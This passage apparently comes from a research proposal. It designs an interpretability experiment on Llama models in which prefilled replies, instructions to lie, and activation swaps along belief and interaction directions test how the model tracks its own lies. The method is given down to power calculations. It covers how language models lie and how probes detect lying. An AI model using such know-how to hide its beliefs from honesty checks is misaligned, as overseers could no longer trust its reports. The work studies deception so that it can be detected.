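Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a sensible model to start with, since Huan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues have found heads in it that matter for lying. It would first have to pass a screening test in which the experimenter, after a prefilled reply, cancels any instruction to lie and asks "Is that true, as far as you know?" If the model doesn't answer correctly at least 90% of the time in every cell, the experiment should move to a larger model, such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

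The test could use 200 plain facts, 40 from each of five topics, about which the model answers consistently when questioned neutrally, as in Ren and colleagues. The prompt must not state the fact. Each fact would be worded two ways, so that the true answer is "yes" once and "no" once. The eight-cell design of prefilled replies then gives 200 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,600 runs. This design also prevents a lie switch from being mistaken for a mismatch feature. To check whether probes track compliance, Von Klinski and colleagues used formatting rules that only the wrong answer followed, and a few such items would be useful to add.

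A prefill might also change the model's belief. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, write that an opening such as "The answer is" is probably harmless, but one containing part of the answer may not be. The experimenter should therefore ask about a related detail after each prefill and drop any fact on which the model's belief has changed.

Three topics, with 120 facts, serve to estimate the belief direction **u** and the interaction direction **w** on the tokens of the reply. The other 80 facts are for testing. Three interventions are then enough to distinguish the hypotheses:

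1. Reverse the belief at the question, before the model processes the reply, and keep the words fixed.
2. Let the model process the reply normally, then swap only the belief, along **u**, in the stored activations of the question and the reply.
3. Swap only **w** on the reply, between all sixteen pairs of cells and between different topics.

The outcome is the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit on the follow-up question, averaged with the "no" logit minus the "yes" logit on "Is that false, as far as you know?" Using logits avoids an error Shkolnikov describes, mistaking a randomly sampled answer for the one the model favoured.

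| Intervention | Separate readouts | Bundle | Mismatch variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the belief before the reply | The report shifts the same way under both replies, or not at all | It shifts in opposite directions | It shifts in opposite directions |
| Swap **u** after the reply | Same as above | It shifts in opposite directions | No change |
| Swap **w** after the reply | No change | No change | It follows the source's mismatch |

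The last two rows matter most because a bundle and a mismatch variable give opposite results in both. If neither swap changes the report but reversing the belief earlier does, the model may be comparing its belief with the text again when asked, or the directions may be wrong. Whole-state patching would help distinguish these two explanations. The experiment also needs matched random directions as a control.

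With 80 test facts, each pair of cells has 80 swaps under each instruction, so the standard error of a success rate is at most 5.6 percentage points. This is small enough to distinguish a mismatch variable that works 80% of the time from a candidate that works 50% of the time. The **w** swaps total 16 × 80 × 2 = 2,560, which takes 5,120 short runs with both follow-up questions.
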